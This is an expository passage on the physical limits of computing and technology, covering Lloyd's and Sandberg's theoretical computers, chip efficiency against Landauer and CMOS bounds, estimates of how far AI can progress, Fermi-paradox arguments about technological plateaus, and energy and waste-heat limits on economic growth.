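Lloyd combined these limits in an imaginary computer with the mass and volume of a laptop. It uses all the energy in its mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, for computing. Dividing twice that energy by *πħ* gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory holds 2.13 × 10³¹ bits, each of which can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second.

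Nobody expects to build this machine, because it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 590 million kelvin to use all its energy for computing. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The radiation would exert a pressure of 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals on the walls, more than 100 million times Sandberg's estimate of the pressure at which diamond would collapse. The designer would also need complete control over this plasma, whereas existing quantum computers run at low energies so that people can control them.

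The computer must also get rid of its errors, which it can do only by radiating them through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun produces. At that power, the energy equivalent of its entire mass would pass through it in less than a nanosecond.

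Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary solid matter, with one bit stored on each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. Electrical forces between the particles would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ per second overall. This is about 50 billion times lower than his maximum but requires no explosion, so it is a better guide to what a very advanced civilisation might build. Getting data in and out would still be hard, because reading or writing even 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years.

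Gravity may also lower the maximum. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for Lloyd's machine that are a thousand times tighter when it works in parallel and a billion times tighter when it performs operations one after another.

### How the limits constrain one another

Sandberg asked what the same physics implies for computers as large as planets or larger. The properties he examined (density, speed, size, heat and communication delay) limit one another.

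Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular memory could store a bit in about ten atoms, or 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Molecules cannot switch much faster than 10¹⁵ times a second, because each switch would then involve more energy than the bonds that hold them together. A computer that approached both figures would have to be almost entirely reversible. If a conventional computer held only 10¹² bits in a cubic centimetre and erased each of them 10¹⁵ times a second, it would produce almost three million watts of heat even at Landauer's minimum, enough to vaporise the material.

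Heat limits size because a sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If it produces *P* watts per cubic metre and radiates at temperature *T*, its largest possible radius is 3σ*T*⁴/*P*, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. At 1,000 kelvin, a sphere producing one watt per cubic metre could have a radius of up to 170 kilometres. At the human body's rate of roughly 1,400 watts per cubic metre, the limit falls to about 120 metres. Large external radiators would relax this limit, but they add mass and lengthen connections.

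Cooling a computer reduces the energy needed to erase each bit, but it also reduces the number of bits the computer can erase per second. The energy per erasure is proportional to temperature, while the heat a surface can radiate is proportional to the fourth power of temperature. A computer at 30 kelvin needs a tenth as much energy per erased bit as one at 300 kelvin, but the same surface can support only a thousandth as many erasures per second.

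Gravity also limits size. A solid diamond sphere would begin to crush its own centre at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres, roughly 1.5 times the Earth's. Denser matter leads to collapse. Sandberg's most extreme design packs 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms into a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres and relies on rotation to keep it from collapsing. A mass *M* normally becomes a black hole if its radius is less than 2*GM/c²*, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. For this design, that radius is about 740,000 kilometres. The design fails because its surface would have to move faster than light to prevent collapse.

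Communication delay matters most in fast machines. Sandberg measures it by the number of processing cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. For the human brain the number is about one, because a nerve signal takes about a millisecond to travel ten centimetres and neurons work on a similar time scale. In a computer that switches every picosecond, light travels only 0.3 millimetres per cycle, so a larger computer has to work as many separate processors that often wait for signals from one another. A human-like mind acts as a whole over roughly a tenth of a second, so it could extend no further than 30,000 kilometres without slowing down.

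One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is subject to all these constraints. It is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, kept at 4 kelvin. Light takes 0.03 seconds, or 30 billion switching times, to travel from its centre to its surface. Communication lines fill almost the whole interior, and the processors form a layer only 1.35 kilometres thick at the surface. The sphere can radiate 10 billion watts, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. The layer has room for about 5 × 10²⁸ processors of the size Sandberg specifies. (His figure of 5 × 10³⁷ must be a mistake, since that many would fill more than 400,000 such spheres.) If each processor performed just one operation per picosecond, Zeus could erase at most one bit for every 200 million operations.

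A cloud of processors around a star like the Sun, at the Earth's distance, could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus, because it would have far more energy and surface area. But a message across the cloud would take 11 minutes on average. Zeus would therefore be better for programs whose parts must communicate often, and the cloud for programs that erase a lot of data.

### Why claimed limits often prove loose

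Even a correct physical limit can be of little use in predicting what engineers will achieve. Lloyd estimated that if computers kept doubling in power every two years, they would take about 250 years to reach his maximum. In 2014, the semiconductor industry projected in its roadmap that this trend would last only another 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. Markov calls energy-based bounds such as Lloyd's too loose to affect practical computers.

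Other limits are close to what current technology achieves but rest on assumptions that engineers can avoid. Chipmakers draw circuits with light, and a standard optics formula gives the smallest spot that a lens can focus. For the commonly used 193-nanometre lasers, the formula gives features of about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used these lasers to make chips of the 45- and 22-nanometre generations, and later the 14-nanometre one. They changed the angle of the light and deliberately distorted the stencils so that the blur produced the shape they wanted. This was possible within the laws of optics because the formula described only one way of using a lens.

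Forecasters can also overlook important limits. Markov recalls that the industry once expected a generation of processors to run at 10 gigahertz, but heat and other obstacles held it to 3 to 4 gigahertz. A list of known limits may therefore be missing some that will stop engineers, even if they find ways around others on the list.

Work by the computer scientist David Fisher gives one tight limit, which holds whatever processors are made of, as long as they have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. In three-dimensional space, a signal can reach a number of processors proportional to *t*³ within *t* time steps. Each processor can perform at most *t* steps, so together they perform at most about *t*⁴. A task of *N* steps therefore takes at least about *N*^(1/4) time steps, even with unlimited processors. For a trillion-step task, the minimum is about 1,000 time steps. On a flat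 chip, the exponent is 1/3 and the minimum is about 10,000.

### If the known laws are wrong

All these bounds assume that the relevant physics is right. Vinge, replying to Benford in 1998, thought that some apparent "immutable barriers" might be human misconceptions. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) makes a similar objection to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had argued that fundamental limits could prevent runaway growth in intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that limits exist but thinks they may be too far away to matter, and adds that physical constants may change over time. The evidence for changing constants is poor. Comparisons of atomic clocks show that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electric forces, currently drifts by less than one part in 10¹⁷ a year, if it drifts at all.

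One reply to Vinge is that experiments have tested the relevant laws very thoroughly at ordinary energies, and a new theory has to agree with the old one where the old one has passed its tests. Relativity, for example, replaced Newton's mechanics without changing how strong a bridge can be. The reply applies even to Lloyd's computer, in which a typical particle has about as much energy as an X-ray photon, far below the energies accelerators have explored. His calculations leave tested physics only when he imagines compressing the one-kilogram computer into a black hole, where the outcome would depend on an unknown theory of quantum gravity.

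But well-tested laws do not rule out undiscovered processes. A chemist in 1890 could have measured every known fuel and concluded that a kilogram of anything yields at most about 140 million joules, the figure for burning hydrogen. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 yields about 80 trillion joules, more than a hundred thousand times as much, and its discovery contradicted none of the chemical measurements. The chemist's limit would have been a summary of known processes, like the chipmakers' focusing limit. A bound such as *mc²* is much safer because it follows from a principle that covers undiscovered processes too.

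Another argument against faster-than-light travel is that no visitors appear to have come to Earth. If such travel were possible, explorers could have reached us from an enormous part of the universe. The argument is weak, because there may be no other civilisations, or they may not want to come. For example, suppose someone gives faster-than-light travel a 1% chance of being possible, and expects to see no visitors with probability 80% if it is possible and 95% if it is not. Seeing none lowers the 1% only slightly, to about 0.84%. Slower ships would also have had time to cross the galaxy many times, so even if faster-than-light travel is impossible, the absence of visitors needs an explanation, which may also account for the absence of faster ships.

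The bounds differ in how much of known physics they rely on, and so in how likely they are to survive a new theory.

| Bound | Ways round it in known physics | Prospects under new physics |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from matter, *mc²* | None known | Strong: fails only if energy conservation or relativity does |
| Heat from erasing a bit, *kT* ln 2 | Compute reversibly, or work at a lower temperature | Strong: needs only one-to-one laws and the counting of states |
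| Speed of light, *c* | Possibly wormholes | Strong for ships and signals in ordinary space |
| Time to flip a bit, *πħ*/2*E* | None for a complete flip; Jordan's method for operations | Good while quantum mechanics holds |
| Information in a region, 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) | None known | Less certain where gravity is strong |

Landauer's bound is probably the most durable, because it does not depend on what computers are made of. Physicists replaced the theories of motion and matter in the twentieth century, but the statistical reasoning behind the bound still held. New physics could make the bound less important, for example by providing a colder place to put the heat. The *mc²* bound could also hold but matter less if people found an energy source other than fuel.

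Getting around the speed of light would undermine the other physical limits more than breaking any other limit would. General relativity has solutions that describe wormholes, or shortcuts through space, although Sandberg notes that holding one open seems to require negative energy and that a theorem excludes them under plausible conditions. A wormhole would shorten the delays inside a large computer. If one end travelled at close to light speed and came back, the wormhole might also carry signals into the past. A computer could then receive an answer before doing the calculation, so limits on operations per second would no longer determine how long users waited for a result. Most physicists expect some effect to prevent this, but nobody has proved that one does.

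## How far present technology is from its bounds

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimated how much further AI can improve in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). They published it as a rough research note to get feedback, and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They leave out regulation and other human constraints, which might stop progress much sooner.

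Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better computer chips, or works with robots to build more chips. In simple models of these loops, progress goes to infinity, but they expect each loop to level off at an effective limit. They measure the distance to that limit in *effective compute*, which counts every improvement as if it were extra computing power. For example, a training method that gives the same results with half the computing power doubles effective compute.

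### The room left for AI

One estimate of how much software could improve starts from human learning. A brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. The estimate assumes that training GPT-6, which did not exist when the estimate was made, would take 10²⁹ operations, each as useful as one in a brain. Software would then have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person. Improving on the brain adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen, and the estimate uses the midpoint of twelve.

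In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden list possible improvements on the brain. The largest is more data. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces in thirty years. A rule of thumb for language models would give it 20 pieces per connection, so they guess that more data could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. They allow a factor of 3 to 300 for better teaching material, 3 to 100 for escaping biological constraints such as slow nerve signals, and smaller factors for four other improvements. Multiplied together, these factors give a range of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. They cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice.

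In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson said he had asked various people to guess how large each gain might be, and he called the resulting limits "especially speculative". The largest measured gain in training efficiency that he and Houlden cite is two orders of magnitude over three years. The figure of twelve orders of magnitude is therefore a guess at how far a trend might continue beyond any recorded gain.

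Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit limits chips to about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature. When a chip multiplies two eight-bit numbers and keeps an eight-bit result, it loses at least eight bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill round this up to ten, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put current chips at about 10¹³, which leaves room for roughly six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement, or more if engineers can make reversible computers work.

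Energy limits chip production. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3%. The note supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase total energy supply 3,000 times. Together these would let chip production grow by about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another nine.

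Better software alone could thus raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, and better software and chips together by about 18. Building more chips as well would bring the total to 23 with energy collected on Earth, or 32 with all of the Sun's energy. These estimates are not equally reliable, because astronomers know the Sun's output accurately but nobody has measured a limit for software. Even fast growth uses little of the available energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a projection by the International Energy Agency that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. That is about half an order of magnitude, out of the 14 that building more chips could add with all of the Sun's energy.

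### A closer limit for silicon

Landauer's minimum is a physical bound for chips that erase information, but no ordinary chip will reach it, because a switch that used so little energy would keep flipping by accident. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the effective limit for CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all of today's processors, by adding up two kinds of energy use.

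1. Switching transistors. They assumed that a reliable switch takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and that a four-bit operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches.
2. Charging wires. Each wire takes an energy of *C* × *L* × *V*², where *C* is its capacitance per metre, *L* its length and *V* the voltage. They allowed lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Since the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations, about 207 times what NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, could do. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the factor might easily be 40 or 1,000. (Ho and colleagues give Landauer's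 minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but the slip is tiny compared with this spread.)

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this result for the first two of their six orders of magnitude. The other four depend on replacing CMOS. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also predicts that going beyond the CMOS limit will take new devices and materials. Past progress gives some reason for optimism, because the energy per operation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and engineers replaced the basic switch in that time, from vacuum tubes to transistors.

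Newer chips have closed little of the gap to the CMOS limit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) collects peak figures from NVIDIA's specifications. The B200 chip of 2024 performs about 4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, 1/70 of the limit, but that figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without them, the B200 is at about 1/145 of the limit, compared with 1/207 for the H100. The R200 of 2026 reaches about 2.5 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, which is 1/190 of the four-bit limit. Sharma estimates that real workloads achieve only about 10¹² operations per joule, because chips use energy for memory, networks and cooling and are idle part of the time.

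Sharma estimates that the human brain performs 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, so a chip at Ho and colleagues' limit would roughly match the top of that range. The comparison is loose because neuroscientists disagree about what counts as an operation. Still, the brain may be a hundred times more efficient than the best chips, so at least a hundredfold improvement in chips looks attainable.

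### Are most technologies near their limits?

Magnus Vinding, who introduced the idea of optimized futures, argues that several technologies are close to their end state. He quotes the physicist Tom Murphy, who says that electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric power and electricity transmission operate at near-perfect efficiency, often around 90%. Vinding adds that long-distance messages have travelled at about the speed of light for many decades, so another such gain in speed is impossible.

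One reader objected that the list was cherry-picked, citing *Grand Futures*, Anders Sandberg's book project on the limits of what civilisations can do. On this view, nearly all technologies are far from their fundamental limits. Heat pumps deliver a fraction of the heat physics allows, farming turns about 0.1% of sunlight into food, and machines that crush rock waste about 99% of their energy. Vinding replied that he had meant Murphy's list as examples of technologies near their limits and had not claimed they were representative.

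The table compares six technologies with their bounds.

| Technology and measure | Present performance | Physical bound | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor: share of electricity turned into motion | about 96% in good industrial motors | 100% | 1.04 times |
| Long-distance cable: signal speed | two-thirds of light speed | light speed | 1.5 times |
| Heat pump: heat delivered per unit of electricity, with outdoors 10 °C colder than indoors | about 4 | about 29 | 7 times |
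| Rock crushing: share of energy that breaks rock | about 1% | 100% | 100 times |
| Fastest spacecraft: speed | 0.064% of light speed | light speed | 1,600 times |
| AI chip: eight-bit operations per joule | 1–2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁹ without reversible computing | about 2 million times |

Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) takes its spacecraft speed from the Parker Solar Probe as it fell past the Sun. The Sun's gravity supplied most of that speed, so the figure overstates what our rockets can do. New Horizons passed Pluto at less than a tenth of that speed.

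Six rows are too few to show what most technologies are like, and nobody has a representative list. Sandberg's examples show that a lot of improvement is physically possible, while Vinding argues that the components that have stopped improving will hold back economic growth. If half the cost of a product comes from steps that cannot get any cheaper, making the other steps a million times cheaper would only about halve the total cost. A few mature technologies could therefore slow growth even if most others had room to improve.

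### How the measure decides the answer

An electric heater turns all of its electricity into heat, but it is still far below the thermodynamic limit for warming a room. A heat pump delivers about four times as much heat as the electricity it uses, because it moves heat from outdoors into the house. The most heat a device can deliver per unit of electricity is *T*ₕ/(*T*ₕ − *T*c), where *T*ₕ is the indoor temperature and *T*c the outdoor temperature, both in kelvin. For a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin) and outdoor air at 10 °C, the limit is 293/10, or about 29, so the electric heater delivers about one twenty-ninth of the maximum.

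The bound for the heat pump also depends on where engineers measure the temperatures. The fluid inside has to be colder than the outdoor air to absorb heat and hotter than the room to give it off. If it runs between 0 °C and 45 °C, the limit is 318/45, or about 7, and a real pump that delivers 4 reaches more than half of that. To get closer to 29, engineers would have to shrink the temperature gaps with much larger heat exchangers, which cost money. A well-insulated house also needs very little heat, so the bound on heat pumps does not set a minimum for the energy needed to keep people warm.

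Even the motor can improve more on some measures than on others. Raising its efficiency from 96% to 99% would increase the output by only 3% but cut the waste heat by three-quarters. Motors might also become lighter or cheaper without any change in efficiency.

Fast spacecraft are harder to build than a comparison of speeds suggests. A ship at 12% of light speed would travel at about 190 times the Parker Solar Probe's record speed, but it would have about 35,000 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram.

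Estimates of how far present technology is from its physical limits vary most for chips. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a transistor uses 10³ to 10⁶ times Landauer's minimum energy each time it switches, while AI hardware as a whole uses 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic limit for each token (a word or piece of a word). The gap per token is larger mainly because a model performs about a trillion operations to produce one token, and the comparison counts nearly all of them as waste. This gap therefore depends partly on software. A better program could perhaps do without most of these operations, but nobody knows how few would be enough.

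The gap between present computers and their physical limits can seem small when measured in years. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding describes humanity as surprisingly close to the limits of computing, citing Lloyd's estimate that reaching them would take about 250 years. But performance would have to double 125 times in that period, an improvement of almost 38 orders of magnitude.

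### What the silent sky suggests

The astronomer Robin Corbet thinks technology may level off not far above its present level. Astronomers have found no confirmed sign of other civilisations, and Corbet explains this with two premises.

1. Technology has a limit, particularly in energy use. Other civilisations may be well ahead of us, but they have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity, and their machines use no unknown physics.
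2. The galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations at about this limit.

If civilisations typically last much longer than our own industrial era, nearly all of them have already reached the plateau. If the plateau is high, some of them could enclose their stars to capture the energy, run powerful beacons or fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes, and we would expect to see the results. We would not expect to see them if the plateau is low, which Corbet calls *mundanity* and prefers because it treats neither humans nor anyone else as exceptional. As evidence, he cites the slowing of Moore's law and the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. He also sees no obvious use for answers to open questions such as what dark matter is made of. He thinks a singularity may never happen and that, if it did, it would change the virtual world far more than the physical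 one.

A low plateau does not explain the absence of probes, since Corbet accepts that designs based on current or near-future technology might reach 12 to 20% of light speed. He therefore also proposes that civilisations lose interest. After meeting perhaps a hundred others at the same level, they no longer think another meeting is worth the cost or the risk of their probes turning on them. He admits that this may be the weakest part of his argument.

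Corbet's own numbers make the difficulty worse. In his illustrative model, the galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, and each explores about 0.1% of it, which takes just under two million years at a thousandth of light speed. If all of them did so, an average star such as the Sun would be within range of probes from about a hundred civilisations. Corbet can reply that most civilisations would pick up their neighbours' radio signals first and never send probes, or that the Earth is too dull to visit. Either reply would make the absence of probes evidence about what civilisations want rather than what they can build.

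The silence may also mean that nobody else is there. Corbet agrees that a galaxy with very few civilisations would be silent, but rejects this explanation because it would make us special. That is a weak reason, since a lone civilisation would also find the galaxy silent, and would be wrong to conclude that it was typical.

The silence of the sky is strong evidence that technology levels off at a low plateau only for people who are already confident that the galaxy is inhabited. Suppose that, before we consider the silence, a low and a high plateau are equally likely and there is a 50% chance that we are alone. If we are alone, silence is certain. If we have company, suppose the chance of silence is 80% with a low plateau and 5% with a high one. The overall chance of silence is then 90% with a low plateau and 52.5% with a high one, so observing silence raises the probability of a low plateau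 from 50% to 63%. If the chance that we are alone were only 10%, the probability would rise to 85%.

Other explanations weaken the inference further. Advanced civilisations might hide from us, or might have changed so much that we cannot recognise them, although Corbet finds these ideas too exotic. Some astronomers argue that searches have covered only a small part of the possible signals. No known physical law limits technology to just above its present level. Chips can still improve at least a hundredfold without new science, and capturing a star's light would take an enormous number of solar collectors but no new physics. If technology does stop advancing early, cost or lack of interest is a more likely reason than a physical bound.

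Corbet's hypothesis is at least testable. He cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet that leaks as much radio as the Earth from 200 parsecs (about 650 light years) away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through his model galaxy, about ten would lie within that distance. If the telescope finds none, either civilisations are rarer than he supposes or they leak less radio than we do.

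### How long it would take to reach the limit

Six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, is about 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At one doubling every two years, that takes 40 years. At one every three months, it takes 5 years.

Chip efficiency has recently improved more slowly than either rate. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for graphics chips. At that pace, a million-fold improvement would take 54 years, and the 200-fold improvement left in CMOS would take about 21 years. The five-year figure uses the three-month doubling time that Davidson and Houlden assume for recent AI software, so it requires chip design to speed up roughly elevenfold and stay at that pace.

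Progress is unlikely to keep a constant pace near a limit. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They estimate that *r* will be about 1.2 when AI can fully automate AI research, and assume that it falls steadily to zero at the limit. After each doubling, the time needed for the next one is multiplied by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress (their central estimate is 0.3). Each doubling is therefore quicker than the last until *r* falls below 1, after which doublings take longer and longer.

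Their formula applies to software, but it also shows how falling returns would slow progress across a gap of 20 doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, the first ten take about two and a half years. The fifteenth is complete within five years and the eighteenth after about 11. The nineteenth takes eight and a half years, and the last takes 39. All 20 take about 58 years, instead of the 5 they would take at a constant three months each, although technology is within a factor of four of the limit for the last 47 years. The exact times depend on guesses about *r* and *p*, but the final doublings will take longer in any model where returns fall to zero.

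Moving data could also slow the last doublings. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the energy for fetching a 64-bit number from separate memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. The efficiency of moving data has not improved in proportion to that of arithmetic. If a computer used half its energy for arithmetic and half for moving data, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would only double its efficiency. Any further gain would have to come from shorter wires or memory closer to the processor.

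Physical production takes time, no matter how capable the designer is. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies the time each pass through the feedback loop takes as a neglected factor with a pivotal effect on growth. If designing, making and testing a new generation of chips takes a year, each generation has to be 16 times as efficient as the last for efficiency to double every three months. Manufacturing a leading-edge chip already takes about three months. Software has a similar delay, because developers have to train each new AI model. Davidson and Houlden accounted for this delay in their model by using some of the software gains to shorten training, and their results changed very little.

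Finally, buyers may stop paying for efficiency. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and by Ho and colleagues' figures it would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Halving its energy use would have saved the owner $1,500, less than 5% of the total cost, and halving it again would have saved only $750. Savings matter more where electricity is scarce or if chips become much cheaper, but each halving still saves half as much energy as the one before.

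## Running out of accessible matter and energy

Energy does useful work only once, because it ends up as heat at the temperature of its surroundings, but atoms survive use and people can recycle them, so the material shortage is of concentrated ore. Copper makes up roughly 0.6% of the rock in a typical copper mine and about 0.006% of the Earth's crust. Miners who had exhausted every ore could still get copper from ordinary rock, but they would have to crush about a hundred times as much rock for the same amount of copper. Plentiful energy would make many scarce materials accessible, so it makes sense to count the available energy first.

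### The energy ladder

People use energy at an average rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth intercepts sunlight at 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, 8,500 times as much, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 19 trillion times as much. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by their energy use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available to its planet, and a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star.

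If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches *n* times today's level after ln *n* / ln(1 + *g*) years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that it grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. At 2.3% a year, which is almost a tenfold increase every century, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,300. If it doubled every year, it would reach these levels in 13 and 44 years.

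When energy use grows exponentially, the time until a supply runs out depends on the logarithm of its size, so even a huge error in estimating the supply changes the date very little. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That would last 25 billion years at today's rate of use, but only about 880 years if use grew by 2.3% a year. At that growth rate, a second supply of the same size would add 30 years.

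Nachtrieb and Smith also argue that AI could raise the growth rate to 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres. Energy use would then reach the sunlight limit in about 60 years and the Sun's output in about 200. These dates are too early even if the growth rate is right, because they apply 15% growth to all the energy people use today. Data centres use so little of that energy that, at 15% a year, they would take about 40 years to match today's total.

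### How fast industry could grow

Energy use would double every year only if industry grew about thirty times faster than it does now. People who take this possibility seriously call it an *industrial explosion*, in which AI would run robots and factories that build more robots and factories, with little or no human labour. Today a new factory needs human workers, but if machines did all the work, their number could grow as fast as they could copy themselves.

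American manufacturing gives a rough idea of how fast industry could replicate itself. In 2022, manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings, equipment and other capital. If they had made only more capital, they could have replicated that stock in about two years. AI that ran every factory as well as the best ones might halve that time. But the estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, which would have to grow at the same pace.

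Growth might also speed up, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Suppose the number of robots doubles in the first year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings until the robots double about every six weeks, as fast as a rat population in good conditions. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would then take just under eight years, instead of thirty at the initial rate.

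A billionfold increase from 100,000 robots would give 10¹⁴. If each ran on 100 watts, about as much as a human body, they would use 6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. After four more doublings, which would take less than half a year at six weeks each, they would use nearly all of it. People might well stop the growth before then, for example by refusing to give up the land.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that physical limits are real but too distant to prevent explosive growth this century, since energy use could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to think such growth could start, but it also suggests the growth would be short, because energy use that doubled every year would rise by four orders of magnitude in about 13 years.

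Going further means collecting sunlight in space, which takes a lot of matter. A cloud of collectors surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance, at one kilogram per square metre, would have a mass of 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, about 85% of the mass of Mercury. Thinner collectors, or collectors closer to the Sun, would need less.

### Waste heat

Waste heat would limit an industry confined to the Earth before it used all the sunlight, because nearly all the energy people use turns into heat. Energy from nuclear reactors, fossil fuels or solar collectors in space adds to the heat the Earth already receives. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the current addition at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. If waste heat grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the greenhouse figure in about 185 years.

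A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives, and this radiation is proportional to the fourth power of temperature. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin. If people add *Q* watts per square metre, the average temperature rises to 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) kelvin, provided the air and clouds stay the same.

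Balbi and Lingam consider two thresholds of warming. According to ecological models they cite, warming of 6 kelvin might make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Warming of 42 kelvin would put so much water vapour into the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans to space. By the formula, people would cause 6 kelvin of warming by using 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts and 42 kelvin by using 8.8 × 10¹⁶ watts.

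*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) uses an intermediate threshold of 12 kelvin and calculates that 2% growth would reach it by 2370. Even at 1% a year, energy use would cross the 6-kelvin threshold in about 630 years and the 42-kelvin one in about 840.

(Balbi and Lingam also derive a general ceiling on a planet's energy use, of at most about 10¹⁵ watts. This is too low by a factor of more than a thousand, apparently because they measured sunlight in multiples of what the Earth receives and then treated the result as watts per square metre.)

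Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same light. If a black panel covers ground that reflects 30% of sunlight, the extra heat is 30% of the light that falls on the panel. A perfect panel would turn all that light into electricity, so it would add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt it supplied. A 30% efficient panel would add one watt. Covering the whole planet with perfect panels would warm it by about 27 kelvin and make much of it uninhabitable, even if civilisation used no other source of energy.

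In practice, a shortage of land would limit solar power on Earth much earlier. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, cite an estimate that renewable sources could supply between 200,000 and 1 million terawatt-hours a year, given competing uses of the land. The upper figure is an average of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ watts, less than six times today's total energy use. This effective limit is less than a thousandth of the physical bound.

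| Level of energy use | Watts | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables on Earth, highest land-use estimate | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 77 | 2.5 |
| 6 kelvin of warming from waste heat | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 275 | 9 |
| 42 kelvin of warming from waste heat | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 370 | 12 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 400 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1,300 | 44 |

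Hein and Rudelle derive a limit on the size of the economy from the heat limit. They found that between 1960 and 2015, gross domestic product (GDP) rose in proportion to energy production to the power of 1.48, so when energy production doubled, GDP became 2.8 times as large. They assume that the economy cannot grow once the Earth has warmed by 7 kelvin, and that greenhouse gases will account for 2 to 5 kelvin of this.

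With unlimited fusion or space-based solar power, the formula allows an economy roughly 1,800 to 7,000 times as large as in 2017. At 2% annual growth, GDP would reach that size in about 380 to 450 years. The exponent is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from 55 years of data and has to hold for centuries.

Engineers could offset waste heat by shading the Earth from space, but only up to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the amount of sunlight the Earth now absorbs, because beyond that there would be no more sunlight to block. They could also move industry off the planet. Machines could tolerate a hotter Earth than humans can, so the heat limit constrains a post-singularity economy on Earth much more if somebody wants to keep the planet habitable for humans.

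### Starlight and stellar mass

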